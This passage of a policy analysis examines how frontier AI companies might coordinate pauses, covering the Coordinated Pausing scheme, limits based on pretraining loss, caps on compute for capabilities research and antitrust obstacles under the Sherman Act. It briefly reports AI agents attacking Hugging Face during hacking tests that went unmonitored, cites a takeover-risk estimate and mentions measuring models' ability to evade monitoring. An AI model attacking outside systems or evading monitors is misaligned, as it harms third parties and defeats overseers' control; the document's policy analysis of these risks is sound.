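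Most of these differences make the problem harder in AI. If commercial pressure could affect regulators who had a clear rule and a familiar machine, it can probably affect officials who have neither. But Davis-Besse and Boeing are famous because something went wrong, so they show how pressure can affect regulators, but not how often. In 2001 the NRC got the other eleven high-risk plants to inspect on time or nearly on time.

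The Gujarat reforms would fit best where a second person can check an AI company's claims. An outside body could assign an evaluator and pay for a random sample of back-checks on whether the company ran the tests it reported, kept its promised safeguards switched on and monitored its agents. An inspector could have noticed, without a science of alignment, that OpenAI had not been running its monitors on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

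## Limits agreed among rival companies

Better auditors and firmer regulators can change what people know about a company's model and whether anyone can make the company stop, but they do little about what its competitors do in the meantime. In 2026 the leading AI companies began to discuss limits that would apply to all of them, so that none would fall behind by being careful. Such limits address competitive pressure more directly than a committee or a trust can. But American law treats agreements among competitors to hold back products very harshly, and by early December the companies had announced no such agreement.

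### Why one company can't remove the pressure

A pledge, a safety committee, a trust and an embedded evaluator each apply to only one company. If all four worked perfectly and stopped a release for six months, rivals would keep selling, and some of the company's customers and researchers would leave. Even a trustee with no shares would have to ask whether the company would still matter after the pause, so competition can influence people who have no money at stake.

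Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that AI companies face a collective action problem, in which each believes it gains by not pausing. Anthropic cited the same problem when it gave up its pledge to pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on AI companies to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

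A pause by only one company may also leave a less careful rival in the lead. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating any wider process for deciding what to do next.

### What a lone pause can still do

A pause by one company can reduce risk if the danger adds up across companies. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example with three leading companies, each adding about 1% a month to the chance that AI irreversibly takes control. The total is about 3% a month, and one company's pause would cut it to about 2% if the other two carried on as before. The pause would lose its benefit only if it made the other two faster or more careless, which might happen, but a claim that it would needs evidence.

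A leader's pause may also slow the companies behind it. AI Futures puts the United States four to eight months ahead of China, yet estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms. A pause by one American company should also slow the American rivals that copy it, though to a lesser degree.

A company that stops first can also set an example. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic delayed a training run two months later. Nobody has shown that the first pause led to the second. But neither company waited for a treaty, and legislators can now cite both when told that pausing is impossible.

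Companies can also use the claim that others would continue to excuse almost anything. Felstead notes that each company may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, but they can't all be right. The argument also applies only to harms that a rival would cause anyway. If OpenAI had suspended its hacking tests in early July, no competitor's agents would have attacked Hugging Face in their place. Rivalry is a serious objection to halting frontier development for a year, but a weak one to withdrawing a faulty model or testing it for another two weeks.

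### Coordinated pausing

Felstead calls *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the most developed proposal for companies to pause together. The scheme ties each pause to a failed test, so companies would stop only when someone had found a specific danger.

1. Developers or outside auditors test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.

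2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.

3. The developer or an auditor notifies the other developers.

4. The other developers pause their own work on similar models and restrict those already in use.

5. The developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.

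6. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

Under this scheme, when one company reports a bad result, its rivals have to stop as well, so it doesn't lose its customers to them. This improves on any promise a company can make alone. But every member would lose money whenever one failed a test, so they would all have a reason to prefer an easy test.

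OpenAI's warning about Astra in August 2026 shows where the scheme might break down. Under it, Anthropic and Google would have had to pause work on similar models once OpenAI could not rule out a Critical cyber capability. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as similar, so Anthropic could have argued that Mythos, which selected defenders were already using, was different enough to stay available. Alaga and Schuett also leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts thought that companies should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but this is easy to support because the level of danger is not defined.

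Companies might also misuse the scheme. Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. If the companies signed a contract, one could pay the penalty and carry on.

### The calls for a joint slowdown

Anthropic said in its June essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced companies, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic gives up nothing until someone sets up an arrangement that meets them.

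In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could later be used to deliberately slow automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. The letter, as quoted by Vanderpool, referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories experience this pressure directly, and many of them presumably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown.

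### A limit based on pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after only the first stage of training. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Perplexity expresses the same measure as a number of equally likely choices for the next word fragment. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 between those two points.

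Pachocki proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A limit on loss would account for progress from better algorithms, which a limit on the computing power used for training would miss. Publishing the figures put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because it gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

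However, loss leaves out a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores even though they came almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published a reply and the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks, the first of which Mowshowitz had already raised. He illustrated that first drawback by comparing OpenAI's models on a capability index that Anthropic keeps. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) give the figures.

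| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while letting through o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat. A company could easily adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. His third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to work more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

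The companies' figures aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own private code. A limit of 0.76 at OpenAI might correspond to a different figure at Anthropic. An outside tester could partly solve this by running every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character, since models divide text into fragments differently.

Kaplan would also track how capable a model is once all its training is finished, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He would involve outside evaluators, whom OpenAI's essays leave out. Pachocki had never proposed using loss alone, so the two scientists' positions are closer than the exchange makes them look. Neither company has published a figure at which it would stop.

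### Capping the computing power used for research

AI Futures proposes measuring both the inputs and outputs of research. Under one of its proposals, a company would use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, so any capabilities work disguised as safety research would help its competitors as much as itself. The US government would enforce these rules, but AI Futures thinks an agreement between companies might be enough for some of its proposals.

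A cap on the share of computing power spent on capabilities research makes slowing down much cheaper, because a company can use the freed chips to serve customers. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from about a fifth to 51%. The company would earn more from its existing models. Its investors would still worry about the next model, but they would have less to complain about than if the chips sat idle.

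Dean and Larsen also describe how outsiders could check the figures. A company would log every computing job, recording who ran it, on which chips and with what data. It would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

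They concede that companies with strong reasons to cheat could defeat this basic method. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error would be tolerable under a 20% cap but larger than the entire 5% that AI Futures would allow.

Companies would also argue about what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to evade it. They would rather include some harmless work than miss real capabilities research. A company could also get around the limits by paying an outside firm to generate training data. AI Futures would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

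### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing the justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and selling products.

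A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it did weigh the benefits. Felstead cites a case in which an engineers' association banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Act. An AI company could reply that its product threatens people who never bought it, and a court might be more sympathetic to that argument. The company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials did not.

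The legal risk depends heavily on the design. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and Felstead assesses the exposure of each.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract between developers | The developers, through penalties | The developers together | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |
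| Shared auditor | The auditor, under a separate contract with each developer | The auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| Legal duty | A regulator | The regulator | Mostly gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Without new legislation, the versions that carry the least legal risk are also the weakest. A company can trust a pause only if its rivals have committed to it and must report failures, submit to checks and face penalties for cheating. Each of those terms would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor best balances what would work with what companies might accept. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

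Pachocki's proposal seems to fall between the voluntary version and the contract. If OpenAI announced a limit and Anthropic independently chose to copy it, there might be no agreement to challenge. The more the companies discussed what the limit should be, the harder it would be to argue that they had no agreement.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

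Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with his proposals that day. The complaint also cites the employees' letter from July.

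The plaintiffs may struggle to prove a deal, because praising a rival's essay is not the same as agreeing to delay a product. But courts can infer an agreement from what companies say and do, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both since slowed some of their work. Although each gave its own reasons, a lawyer could present those decisions as part of a deal. That gives any company considering a pause, even on its own, a reason to hesitate.

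Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, said AI could "kill us all" if profit-making companies controlled safety through self-serving private agreements. He objects to those companies setting the limits, though his clients' claim is based on getting less for their subscriptions.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Companies later approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase implies that the companies want the exemption more to protect themselves from competitors than to make their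 models safer.

Some safety work may not need an antitrust waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves companies more room to cooperate than the dispute suggests. Felstead opposes a general exemption. He wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when they would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright. The two agencies had already opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Official guidance would help companies share test methods and warnings, but it would not bind the private plaintiffs or state attorneys general who might sue over a pause.

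### What a joint limit would leave in place

A joint limit that worked would remove much of the fear of losing customers to another member. But companies would still have to pay for their data centres, and their employees' shares could still lose value. The members would therefore still want to resume early, and if they chose the limit together, they would all gain from a loose one. Sharing an auditor could add to the risk. If five companies relied on one evaluator and one threshold, they could all pass the same dangerous point believing they were safe, whereas with separate evaluators they might make different mistakes. In the beta-factor model, the agreement would weaken one common cause of failure, competition for customers, but might introduce another, the shared evaluator and threshold.

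Compliance is hardest to verify when a company has the most to gain by cheating. If four companies pause training and a fifth secretly continues, the fifth could emerge from the pause with a lead that the others can't close. Evaluators working inside each company could look for hidden training runs, but they would need to see all the computing power the company uses, including any it rents.

Companies outside the agreement limit how long it can last. On AI Futures' estimate of China's progress, American companies could slow down for at most a year or so, whereas an international agreement might allow a slowdown of years or even decades. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds that the United States has other ways to slow China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. That argument supports a pause of months, but neither it nor AI Futures' estimate supports an indefinite pause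 among American companies alone.

A pause could also suit the companies for reasons unrelated to safety, since it would preserve the leaders' positions and give them longer to earn money from models they have already paid to build. A cartel would want to restrict sales, keep its terms private and shut out newcomers. An honest agreement could instead leave prices alone, publish its rules and expire unless a public body renewed it. The 70% minimum for customers would also help, because subscribers would wait longer for better models but could get more use of the current ones. A court might still object, since AI companies compete largely by improving their models. The percentages would also favour the biggest companies unless the rules exempted small ones, because 5% of a large company's computing power could exceed everything a start-up has.
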